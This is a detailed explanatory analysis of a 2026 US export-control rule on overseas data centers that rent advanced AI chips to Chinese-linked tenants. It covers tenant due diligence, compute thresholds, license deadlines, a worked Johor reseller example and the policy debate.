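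In this sale the documents lead to Shenzhen, so the server maker now needs a license before it ships to Osaka. The chip maker also needs one if it learns of the tenant before exporting to Taiwan. Alternatively, the operator could drop the tenant or cut the tenant's allocation to 700 chips, and the server maker could then record the change and ship. The server maker must not accept a replacement tenant it has reason to doubt, such as a newly formed Malaysian firm that wants the same 1,000 chips a week later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) addressed a similar case when answering a question from chip foundries, in which a customer on the Entity List uses a third party to disguise its involvement. A company that knows this should refuse the business or send BIS all relevant information in a license application.

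The EAR requires every seller to keep its records for five years. The seller should also repeat the main checks before each delivery, in case the tenants have changed.

### The five countries that need a license anyway

The rule separately requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within those countries. A server maker would therefore need a license to ship these chips to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, even if every tenant were a Japanese bank. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores the older license requirements for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which have included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

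This requirement depends on the destination, so the seller's knowledge of the tenants does not matter. An honest mistake is also a weaker defense here, because civil liability under the EAR generally does not require intent. A company that ships to Johor without a license because a clerk misread the rule has still committed a violation.

BIS does not publish evidence of the diversion risk in each country, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. The article also mentions the investigation of Singapore-based Megaspeed for possible export-control violations, though the rule does not cite that case. Brazil is the unusual case. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason for its inclusion is a data center under construction in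 the port of Pecém for ByteDance's TikTok. This is plausible, but BIS has not confirmed it.

If the guess is right, the exception for recommender systems would be of limited use in Pecém, because BIS attaches it to the data-center control. Chips used only to recommend videos could fall outside § 744.24 and still need a license because they are going to Brazil.

The five-country requirement has its own exclusion for American companies. A seller does not need this license if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) or the end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Annual reports and registry documents will usually prove where a company's headquarters or parent is. The "or" suggests that a shipment qualifies if a Malaysian landlord takes delivery of the servers but an American cloud company is the only end user. A seller would be wise to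 confirm that with BIS, especially if the landlord keeps any control over the machines.

A sale to a buyer with an American address may still be subject to other requirements. For example, a buyer with headquarters in California and an ultimate parent in Shenzhen might fit the literal words of the exclusion, but the older ownership test would still require a license for the shipment.

The seller must file monthly reports to use the exclusion, according to Robinson. Whichever company exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file, so several companies in a long supply chain may have to report on the same equipment. A chip maker that relies on a distributor's American customer will need to settle who files and get the customer's details in time for each month's report.

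BIS gave some relief for goods already on their way when the rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster describes it as a conditional 30-day clause for qualifying shipments, which would run until December 19, 2026. In past rules, BIS has usually limited such clauses to goods aboard a carrier, or on a dock for loading, under an actual order. Servers still in a Taiwanese warehouse would probably not qualify, even if the customer had paid for them months earlier.

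### The foundry presumption

Foundries have to find out who designed the chip. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* created a presumption that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-center chips under 3A090.a. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that the presumption applies to "front-end fabricators", which form the circuits on a wafer, and to the companies that assemble, package and test chips. A foundry has to overcome the presumption to treat a chip as something less sensitive, such as a phone processor. According to an April 2026 Federal Register notice, the original rule offered three ways to do this, through designers BIS had approved, designers that met its criteria for "authorized" status, or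 approved packaging companies. Foundries that serve authorized designers have extra know-your-customer and reporting duties, as JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* notes. The November rule narrows these routes for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Before accepting an order from such a designer, a foundry therefore needs the same ownership documents that a server maker needs from a data center. If it can't get them, it should assume that the chip is controlled.

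### Penalties

For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount was $374,474 after the January 2025 inflation adjustment. For large chip sales, the limit is twice the transaction value. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, the order for Osaka is worth $90 million, so the maximum civil penalty for shipping it without a required license would be $180 million.

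Willful violations are crimes, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The government must prove willfulness, which is harder than showing that a seller ignored a high probability.

BIS can also deny a company the right to take part in exports from the United States. For a server maker that depends on American chips, losing that right could be worse than any fine. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million civil penalty over sales to the Chinese company Huawei, without any criminal conviction.

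## What a data-center operator must find out about the users of its chips

A data-center operator has to keep asking about its tenants for as long as the chips run, because a new tenant or a change in an existing tenant's ownership can make a license necessary. An exporter can stop asking about them after its last delivery to the data center.

### Why the rule applies to a foreign operator

BIS has authority over the chips, which remain subject to the EAR wherever they go. The US government has no general authority over a Malaysian company that rents out computers in Malaysia, but because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer, BIS's authority over the chips extends to the company's choice of tenants.

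The Bureau of Industry and Security places the duty on the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". These may be different companies. A landlord often supplies only the building, power and cooling, while a cloud company installs its own servers there and a reseller finds the users. The cloud company clearly must check its customers. The reseller probably must too, since it may be the party that assigns the chips to a Chinese tenant. The landlord's duty is less clear, because it owns the data center but usually can't see who logs in. It would be wise for the landlord to get a written commitment from the cloud company.

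BIS also says it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia has a lot to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators should comply with the new restrictions. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that lenders and investors are reassessing the risks of projects in Johor, the state next to Singapore where many of Malaysia's data centers are. Banks may ask operators there for the same tenant checks that chip suppliers want to see.

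### Screening tenants, from the contract to the files

The program below is one way for an operator to find out whether it needs a license under § 744.24. Some steps follow from the rule, while others are based on BIS guidance or lawyers' advice.

The operator should first record the legal name, registration number, headquarters and source of payment of the company that signs the contract, and compare the name with the US government's screening list. The preamble requires checks on customers in general terms. The guidance BIS issued in May 2025 is more specific and recommends, for example, looking at a new customer's date of incorporation. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes that guidance as part of a shift from broad licensing toward "more tailored, risk-based controls". BIS wrote the recommendations mainly for companies that ship chips, but they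 work just as well for checking an operator's tenants. The recommendations are not binding, though a company that ignored them could face a heavier penalty if it later broke the rules.

To comply with the rule, an operator must trace a customer's ownership to the ultimate parent, because otherwise it can't tell whether the customer is restricted. The company registry may not show where a company has its headquarters. A developer might be registered in the Cayman Islands and have an office in Singapore, while its executives and most of its engineers work in Hangzhou. The operator should ask where the company's management works and get the answer in writing. If the answer is Hangzhou, the safe course is to treat the company as restricted, wherever it is incorporated.

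A large cloud company may have thousands of tenants, most of them tiny. A tenant that rents eight H100s gets a combined TPP of 126,656, about 1 percent of the threshold. It seems reasonable to ask such a tenant only for its headquarters and parent, and to request registry extracts and ownership charts only from tenants that want a hundred chips or more. BIS may not accept that cutoff, so an operator that uses one should write down its reasons. The operator should still ask every tenant for its parent's name, because 100 small accounts may all belong to one group.

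Because the rule covers indirect access, an operator must also identify the users behind resellers. It usually has no contract with these users and must get the information through the reseller. Its contract with the reseller can require the reseller to name each customer, trace each customer's ownership and get the operator's consent before adding anyone new. Without such terms, the operator may have no right to the information. BIS's summary does not mention them, but Morrison Foerster advises data-center operators to review their contracts along with their customer due diligence, and these terms are an obvious addition.

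Some intermediaries sell finished services rather than chips. Suppose a Singaporean company rents 2,000 chips, runs an open language model on them and charges customers in China for each answer. BIS says it is concerned with both training and running advanced models, so a large Chinese customer could be receiving significant compute even though it doesn't choose the chips. But that customer may be using only a small and constantly changing share of the machines. The operator should at least ask the Singaporean company whether any one customer takes up a large part of its capacity.

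Once the operator knows who owns its customers, it has to add up each restricted customer's computing power, including any in linked data centers, and compare the total with the threshold. It should group accounts by ultimate parent. If two subsidiaries of the same Shenzhen company rent 400 H100s each, their combined TPP is 12,665,600, and BIS is unlikely to count them separately just because each has its own contract.

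For a tenant with reserved chips, the operator can multiply the number of chips by the TPP of each. On-demand tenants are harder because their use changes by the hour. An average would be risky, since a tenant that averages 300 H100s may use 1,000 on some nights. A fixed limit on the number of chips an account can use at once is safer and easier to prove afterward. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests considering separate sites or systems for restricted customers, which would simplify the calculation, but the rule does not require this.

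Under the rule, operators also need to watch for changes in a tenant's use or ownership. Growth in use is easy to track because the operator controls how many chips a tenant gets, but ownership can change without the operator's knowledge. If a Shenzhen company buys a Singaporean tenant that uses 1,000 H100s, the tenant becomes a restricted customer on the day the sale closes. An operator that keeps serving the tenant after learning of the sale would be taking a serious risk, although one could argue that it has transferred nothing, because the same people are using the chips for the same work. The operator's contracts should therefore require tenants to give notice before a sale closes and allow the operator to reduce or suspend service.

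Finally, the operator should keep records of its checks, including the answers it received, the date of each check and a log of how many chips each account could use. The EAR requires people under US jurisdiction who take part in controlled transactions to keep records for five years, and a foreign operator might dispute that it is one of them. The November rule amends the record-keeping part of the EAR, although BIS may only have been removing references to the AI Diffusion Rule. Even so, the operator would gain little from disputing the duty, because it has to show its checks to its supplier if it wants more chips, and the records will be its main defense if BIS ever accuses it of knowing about a hidden Chinese tenant.

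### Earlier models of customer screening

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for cloud customers, loosely modeled on banks' checks. American cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, collecting names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses. They would have had to identify each customer's beneficial owners, meaning the people who controlled it or owned at least 25 percent of it. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

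The proposal would have covered a Malaysian-owned cloud company only if it resold an American provider's service. The Department based the proposal on emergency powers over cyberattacks rather than on export controls, so the identity checks were meant to find dangerous people more than companies with a parent in China. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty in January 2025, but an older order behind the identity checks remained in force. The Department appears never to have issued a final rule.

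BIS took a different approach that autumn with its validated end-user program for data centers. An operator could apply for advance approval, which let exporters ship chips to it without a separate license for each sale. In return, the operator had to give BIS information including its current and potential customers, ownership, network design and security measures, and accept on-site reviews by US officials. These requirements went further than the November rule seems to, but the program was voluntary.

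The AI Diffusion Rule replaced this program in January 2025 with two versions, one for companies operating in many countries and one for single countries. BIS does not appear to have approved any data center before it rescinded the rule, and it is unclear whether the rescission made the 2024 version available again. An operator that wants advance approval should ask BIS before preparing an application.

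The policy on chip sales to China that took effect on January 15, 2026, is the closest model. It covers exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Applicants must describe the receiving company's know-your-customer procedures to BIS and list any intended remote users who are located, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent, in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela (Federal Register, 2026).

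If the receiving company rents out its computing power, the applicant must verify that the company will keep out military users and parties on certain US lists. The company also may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes it. To comply, an operator would have to track what its tenants produce as well as who they are. BIS says it will routinely check that the certifications are accurate.

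The list of remote users has no minimum number of chips, so it includes a user in Shanghai who wants only one. It also includes people based on their location, so a German carmaker's engineers in Shanghai would go on the January list, even though they don't make the carmaker a restricted customer under § 744.24. An operator that already keeps this list has most of what the November rule requires, but it needs to add the amount of computing power each customer can use and cover the D:5 countries that the January policy doesn't name.

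### Operators that already serve Chinese companies

BIS gave data centers already supplying significant compute to restricted customers a 90-day period that ends on February 17, 2027. Those that continue without a license after that date "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster places this provision in § 744.24(b)(3), so it is part of the regulation and not just the preamble.

The wording of the threat is unusual, because BIS could have stated directly that continuing without a license would be a violation. One possible reason is that a license requirement under the EAR normally applies to an export, a reexport or a transfer, and an operator that keeps serving the same tenant with the same chips does not obviously do any of these. BIS may therefore have weaker legal authority over existing service than over new service. A threat to future chip supplies would also not worry an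 investment fund that plans to run its current machines until they wear out.

An operator that wants to keep a large Chinese tenant can apply for a license, but it must obtain it by February 17. The EAR give the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, and that period can pause while BIS waits for more information. An operator that files on December 7 has only 72 days before the deadline, so it should ask BIS what happens if the application is still pending then, and prepare to cut off the service in case the answer is unfavorable.

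The operator can also avoid the need for a license by reducing the tenant's capacity to 12,000,000 TPP or less before the deadline. If the tenant's chips are spread over linked sites, separating the sites might have the same effect, but only if the operator stops running them as one system. Or the operator can end the service, which may mean breaking a contract.

An operator whose tenant runs only commercial recommender systems may not need to do anything. The exception comes immediately after the 90-day demand in the preamble, which suggests BIS meant the exception to apply to existing service too. Morrison Foerster treats how the two interact as a separate question, so an operator should get legal advice before relying on this reading.

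The 90 days appear to cover only operators that were already providing the service before publication. An operator that signed a contract in October to supply a Shanghai developer with 1,000 H100s from December seems to need a license before service begins, because it was not supplying the developer before publication. If a tenant had 800 chips in October and wants 1,600 in January, the 90 days may cover the first 800 until February, but the operator should not assume that they cover the additional 800.

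### Was the earlier service legal?

An operator that applies for a license has to tell BIS about its earlier deployments. This is risky because the rule makes assertions about the legal status of such deployments, though Morrison Foerster considers those assertions contestable. If BIS takes the view that some of the deployments already needed a license, the application could contain the evidence against the operator.

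BIS generally has five years to begin a civil penalty case, so it could bring one as late as 2029 over service provided in 2024. The EAR also forbid a company to use or service an item that it knows was exported or transferred in violation of the regulations. An operator that learns its chips were originally shipped illegally could therefore commit a new violation just by keeping them running. BIS reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, but a company that believes it did nothing wrong will be reluctant to report itself.

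There are good grounds to think that remote access alone did not require a license before the November rule. BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing support this view. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and a tenant who logs in from Hangzhou does not receive the chips. When BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023, it asked the public how it might address Chinese companies' use of rented computing, which suggests that the controls did not already cover it. In its summary of the November rule, BIS says that the rule "establishes new restrictions".

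BIS could answer that the problem in many cases was the shipment, not the remote access. By BIS's account, the older ownership test already required companies to get a license to export advanced chips "for" entities based in D:5 countries or Macau. If a Malaysian company bought 5,000 chips at a Chinese developer's request, with the developer's money and for the developer's sole use, BIS could argue that the developer was the real buyer and the Malaysian company a front. It could also argue that a tenant with exclusive control of a hall of servers for five years has in effect received them. The company that wrote to BIS in 2009 asked about grid and cloud services, not about a hall set aside for one customer.

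The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might also use the EAR's ban on transactions that a company enters into with intent to evade the regulations. BIS says in its press release that it designed the rule to stop companies from using remote computing to circumvent existing restrictions. But arranging one's business to stay outside a restriction is not necessarily evasion, particularly when the agency has said in writing that the restriction does not apply. BIS would need evidence of something more, such as false statements to a supplier.

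BIS could also base an argument on the AI Diffusion Rule, whose worldwide license requirement remained in the regulations until November 2026. It could say that a company serving mainly Chinese developers was never one of the "bona fide operators" that its May 2026 guidance allowed to keep using their chips. This looks like its weakest argument, because BIS did not define that term and a court might well object to penalizing companies that relied on the government's promise not to enforce the rule.

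An operator that rented spare capacity to a Chinese company on ordinary commercial terms probably has the stronger argument, while one that existed only to hold chips for one Chinese company probably has the weaker one. Many deployments will fall between the two, and their operators should have a lawyer review the original purchase before they apply to BIS for a license.

### A reseller in Johor

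Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Johor runs 30 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each with a TPP of 2,880,000. Since August 2026 it has rented ten of them to a reseller in Singapore. The company knows the reseller has Singaporean owners but has never asked about the reseller's customers.

In Johor, some data centers have several companies between the building and the user of the chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL. The report does not establish that anyone broke the law, but it shows why an operator can't check only the company that signed the contract.

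In early December the operator asks the reseller for a list of its customers and their parents. The reseller refuses, saying that the names are confidential, but adds that none of its customers is among the seven US-blacklisted companies that, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026), Malaysian operators should avoid. This doesn't answer the operator's question, because a company can be a restricted customer under § 744.24 based on its headquarters and parent, even if it isn't on a blacklist.

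The operator then tells the reseller that without the list it will cut the allocation from ten racks to four. Four racks have a total TPP of 11,520,000, which is below the threshold even if a single Chinese company uses all of them. The reseller gives in and sends the list:

| The reseller's customer | Headquarters | Ultimate parent's headquarters | Racks | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Hangzhou | Hangzhou | 7 | 20,160,000 |
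| Software company | Kuala Lumpur | Shenzhen | 1 | 2,880,000 |
| Animation studio | Tokyo | Tokyo | 2 | 5,760,000 |

The developer trains language models, so the recommender exception doesn't apply to it. It is well above the threshold and was already using the racks before November 19, so the operator has until February 17 to obtain a license or reduce the service.

If the operator chooses to reduce the service, it could cut the developer to four racks, which total 11,520,000 TPP. But the software company is also a restricted customer, and its one rack would bring the combined total to 14,400,000 TPP. Since it is unclear whether BIS adds separate customers together, the cautious choice is to leave the developer with three racks, so that the two companies have four between them. The operator should assign those racks itself and prevent the reseller from moving customers to other racks, or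 the reseller could undo the reduction.

In April 2027 a game company in Chengdu agrees to buy the Tokyo studio. The reseller's new contract requires it to report the purchase before the sale closes. The studio's two racks would bring the restricted customers' combined total to six racks, or 17,280,000 TPP, though no single customer would exceed the threshold. The operator must then ask BIS how to count them, apply for a license or take back two racks.

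The operator may also want to ask how the separate license requirement for transfers within Malaysia applies to ordinary changes of tenant. If a tenant counts as an end user, replacing one Japanese bank with another could be a transfer that needs a license. BIS is unlikely to have intended this, but a written answer would be safer for the operator.

When the operator orders more racks, its supplier will need a license to ship them to Johor, even if every Chinese tenant has left. BIS can then ask who uses the 30 racks already there. It can carry out the threat of "future export restrictions" in Malaysia just by refusing the application.

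## The case for the duty, the case against it, and the case for stricter rules

These duties fall on many companies that have never dealt with the US government. Supporters of the rule think the earlier chip controls could achieve little without these duties, because a Chinese company could rent the chips it could not legally buy. Some supporters also think the rule is too weak.

### Why renting matters

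Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill on remote access in 2025. In support of it, he told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, which gave China "a real tool to sidestep" American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said in June 2026 that China should not be able to dodge the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy", as Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of Lawler's bill, calls the gap "a dangerous loophole".

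The argument is strongest for training. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou rents 5,000 H100s in Johor for three months and trains a language model on them. When the run ends, the developer downloads the weights and has the same model it would have had if the chips had been in Hangzhou. BIS no longer has a separate control on finished models, because the November rule, as Morrison Foerster notes, removed the classification for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. To slow this developer down, the United States has to restrict the computing.

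Renting chips is still worth less than owning them, because the operator can end the service and a tenant doing secret military work would have to trust a foreign company with it. Those drawbacks matter less to a developer that needs the chips for three months than to an army that wants to rely on them for years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fears that a company with this much computing power could train and run models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction or better conventional weapons. It also fears cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation".

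All of these are possible uses of a finished model, whereas the license requirement depends on the amount of computing and the location of the customer's headquarters or parent. An operator would need a license to give the game studio in Chengdu access to 1,000 chips even if nobody suspected the studio of anything on the list. Presumably BIS chose such a broad test because the same general-purpose model can write game dialogue or help with a cyberattack, and nobody can tell from the training run how the owner will use the model. Case-by-case review gives BIS a chance to approve harmless tenants, but whether they get through will depend on how many licenses BIS grants and how quickly.

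Supporters can also argue that companies are better placed than BIS to do the checking. BIS cannot see a lease between a Malaysian operator and a Singaporean reseller, but the operator signed it, knows who pays and controls how many chips each account can use. The server maker knows which building it is shipping to and can refuse to ship. Gottheimer relied on a similar idea when he said that American cloud companies needed legal clarity to "do the right thing and report" misuse of their services. However, a company that signs a lease may still not know who ultimately uses the chips.

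An operator might decide that a large Chinese tenant is worth more than future American chips. BIS therefore also threatens the operator's country with measures ranging from new license requirements to import restrictions. Import restrictions could hurt companies that have nothing to do with data centers, such as a furniture maker or a palm-oil company, so the host government has reasons to act that the operator lacks. The rule's summary does not specify how much a government must do to avoid counting as a country that "tolerates" evasion.

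On November 12, before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). If the law included a power of inspection, a Malaysian official could enter a data center in Johor and demand its customer list, which an American server maker can't do. A few laws like that might achieve more than all the questionnaires that sellers send out.

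### What companies and their advisers object to

Much of the detailed case against the rule has so far come from lawyers. Morrison Foerster writes that parts of the rule were unexpected and will have "major implications for a broad set of industries". The firm suggests that companies consider raising concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations.

One complaint is that companies cannot tell how much checking is enough. BIS demands "robust" due diligence but sets no minimum ownership stake for companies to check for, and it is unclear whether an operator must count separate Chinese tenants together. A company that guesses wrong may find out only when BIS refuses a license or opens a case. Host governments are also unsure what the rule requires. Two days after BIS released the text, Johari was asking Washington to clarify the license requirements and how they affect data-center services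 to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for clearer guidance and for help for companies with licensing.

Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved data-center projects once the US had officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The rule took effect the next day regardless, so an operator that waited for the Malaysian government's notice could have broken US law in the meantime.

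BIS could answer that a precise checklist would tell evaders which documents to prepare, which is a fair reason to leave some judgment to the seller. But the argument is weak when applied to how tenants are counted, because an honest operator with two mid-sized Chinese tenants needs to know whether to count them together, and the answer would give little help to a dishonest one.

Companies must also get information from people they have no contract with, such as a reseller's customers, and BIS may count a refusal against the seller. Operators also have reason to withhold their customer lists, which are valuable to competitors. Google, for example, designs AI chips and runs one of the world's largest cloud services, so an operator buying Google's chips might have to reveal its best customers to a rival.

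BIS also put the rule into effect on publication, without first giving the public a chance to comment on the text. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites the American Action Forum, a policy institute, as saying that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does allow BIS to skip prior notice and comment. It also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review provisions, so a company that considers the threshold arbitrary would have trouble challenging it in court. For most companies, commenting after publication is the practical way to change the rule.

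The timetable makes that harder. Comments close on January 19, 2027, and operators that already serve large Chinese customers need a license by February 17. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have 29 days between those dates to read the comments and publish a correction that could help those operators, so an operator with a serious problem should file early. It can describe its tenants without identifying them publicly, because BIS accepts confidential business information in docket BIS-2026-0628 if the company explains why the material is confidential and supplies a public version.

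Advance notice would also have carried a risk, because a Chinese developer could have used a two-month comment period to sign long contracts and fill data centers before the restrictions began. Companies already had warning that BIS might restrict remote access. BIS had asked the public about rented computing in October 2023, and Wiley calls the new rule "long-awaited". But companies had no chance to point out problems with the threshold or the treatment of linked sites.

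### Will buyers turn to other chips?

The commercial argument is that customers who find American chips too troublesome to buy will buy chips from other countries. The chip industry made this argument against the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, when John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said that the rule risked giving up strategic markets to competitors. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years.

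Huang's figures come from a market where Washington had banned the best American chips and Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese ones. A Malaysian operator with Japanese and American tenants, by contrast, can keep buying Nvidia's chips if it gets a license, and its tenants have usually written their software for those chips. Switching to Huawei's AI chips would also carry legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei chips anywhere in the world could violate the EAR.

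The argument is stronger for an operator whose business depends on Chinese tenants. Mustaffa reports that the rule may put Malaysian projects at risk if they rely on demand from Chinese AI companies. An operator that BIS refuses a license may have no reason to stay with American hardware, and Chinese chips would suit its customers well enough. Nvidia would lose the sale, but it is less clear that the United States would lose much security. As long as Chinese factories can't make enough advanced chips for their own market, each chip they send to Johor leaves one fewer for developers in China.

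Long licensing delays could do more damage than the restriction itself. An operator with no Chinese tenants still needs a license for each shipment to Malaysia, and if approvals take six months, it may look elsewhere. This criticism applies more to the five-country requirement than to the data-center control. It also depends on how quickly BIS processes applications, which is hard to predict from the rule's text.

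### Malaysia and China respond

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim agreed to the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. Anwar had concerns about the restrictions but said Malaysia must also consider the American companies that invest in its semiconductor industry.

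This may be hard to carry out. In Malaysia, the rule is most lenient toward American companies, which are exempt from the five-country requirement, while the investors Anwar wants to protect need licenses. Malaysia can let a Chinese or Singaporean company build a data center, but it cannot supply that company with Nvidia's chips. If Malaysia helps such a company avoid the rule, BIS may decide that Malaysia is tolerating evasion.

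China objects to the whole rule. On November 17 its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called it "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is the Chinese government's usual term for American law applied to dealings outside the United States. Guo complained that Washington is interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. In the Johor example, a Chinese developer rents from a Singaporean company that rents from a Malaysian one, and all three have to take account of an American regulation.

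American allies have made this objection too. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline, and the European Community protested that the measure violated international law. The administration withdrew it within months. The US argued then, as it does now, that a buyer of controlled American technology takes it subject to conditions. That argument is easier to defend for chips a company buys after November 19 than for chips it bought years ago, when BIS had stated in published opinions that renting them out was not an export.

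China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way", according to a statement published in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry asked for consultation, and both ministries said that the rule departed from understandings between the two countries. The statements leave room for a deal, which worries Americans who want the restriction to last.

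### Where the rule may be too weak

A Shanghai developer that now needs a license to rent 10,000 H100s in Osaka could try to rent them in Virginia instead. The new control would apparently not apply there, even though the chips' combined computing power would be 158,320,000 TPP, about 13 times the threshold. The developer could also build its own data center in Virginia, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman pointed out.

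The gap comes from the statute behind the rule. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, according to the agency's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A delivery within the United States is none of these. The Act also lets BIS control what Americans do for certain foreign purposes, such as nuclear weapons, missiles and military intelligence, but training an ordinary commercial model is not among them.

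Data centers in Virginia are in some ways less worrying than those in Johor. American investigators can subpoena an American operator and locate its facilities. A Chinese developer might also hesitate to leave its best model on machines that a US court could order searched. But these protections help only if someone investigates, and the Commerce Department never completed its 2024 proposal to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. An operator in Osaka may therefore now have to know more about a Chinese tenant than an operator in Virginia does. A Malaysian operator could reasonably complain that the rule sends its customers to American competitors.

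In June 2026 Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which deals with renting from cloud providers based in the United States. According to Prokerala, the bill would allow these providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This could make hesitant providers more willing to share what they know. On that description, the bill would neither require providers to check their customers nor stop them from renting to Chinese companies.

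Overseas, a restricted customer could stay under the threshold by splitting its rentals between unrelated operators. Ten rentals of 757 H100s would give it 7,570 chips, if the sites did not count as linked. These chips would be awkward to combine for a single large training run, which requires them to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for running finished models, because each site can answer its own users. A lower threshold would narrow this gap but make operators investigate many more small customers. Adding up one company's rentals across all operators would require a shared register, which no operator can create alone.

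The third weakness is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can reverse its own rules. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule within months and suspended the Affiliates Rule within six weeks of publication. In November 2026, it extended that suspension to January 10, 2027. A company that spent heavily to comply early with either rule may have regretted it, and a Chinese developer might now wait to see whether this rule lasts.

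Relations with Beijing make a reversal more plausible. BIS issued the rule on the day President Trump left for a trip to Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. That same day, ABC News reports, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticized the delay the week before. If the administration would delay restrictions on one company to protect the relationship, it might also trade away this much broader rule, though Trump has not said he will.

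### The Remote Access Security Act

Lawler's *Remote Access Security Act*, as the House passed it, would amend the Export Control Reform Act "to provide for control of remote access of items".

The bill would let BIS control remote access only if the government determined that using the item could pose "a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Baker McKenzie describes the bill as authorizing BIS to extend its controls, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* also describes it as an authorization. This seems more accurate than Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), which describes the bill as prohibiting foreign remote access to controlled items without a license. If the bill is an authorization, nothing would change for tenants until BIS wrote another rule.

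That rule could cover cases that the November one can't easily cover. BIS could require a license before an operator in Virginia rents to the Shanghai developer, because the developer's remote access would be enough, even if no chip left the country. BIS could also deal directly with operators that already had Chinese tenants, because continued access could require a license even if the operator had transferred nothing.

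The bill also covers remote access to controlled software and technology, not only chips, so BIS could reconsider its 2014 opinion on programs that foreign customers run on American servers. This breadth gives cloud companies reason to be wary. The serious-risk condition would limit how BIS could use the power, but providers would not know which of their ordinary services were covered until BIS issued the regulations.

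The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026. Lawler brought it up under suspension of the rules (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The vote was 369 to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate version has two Republican sponsors, Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democratic ones, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

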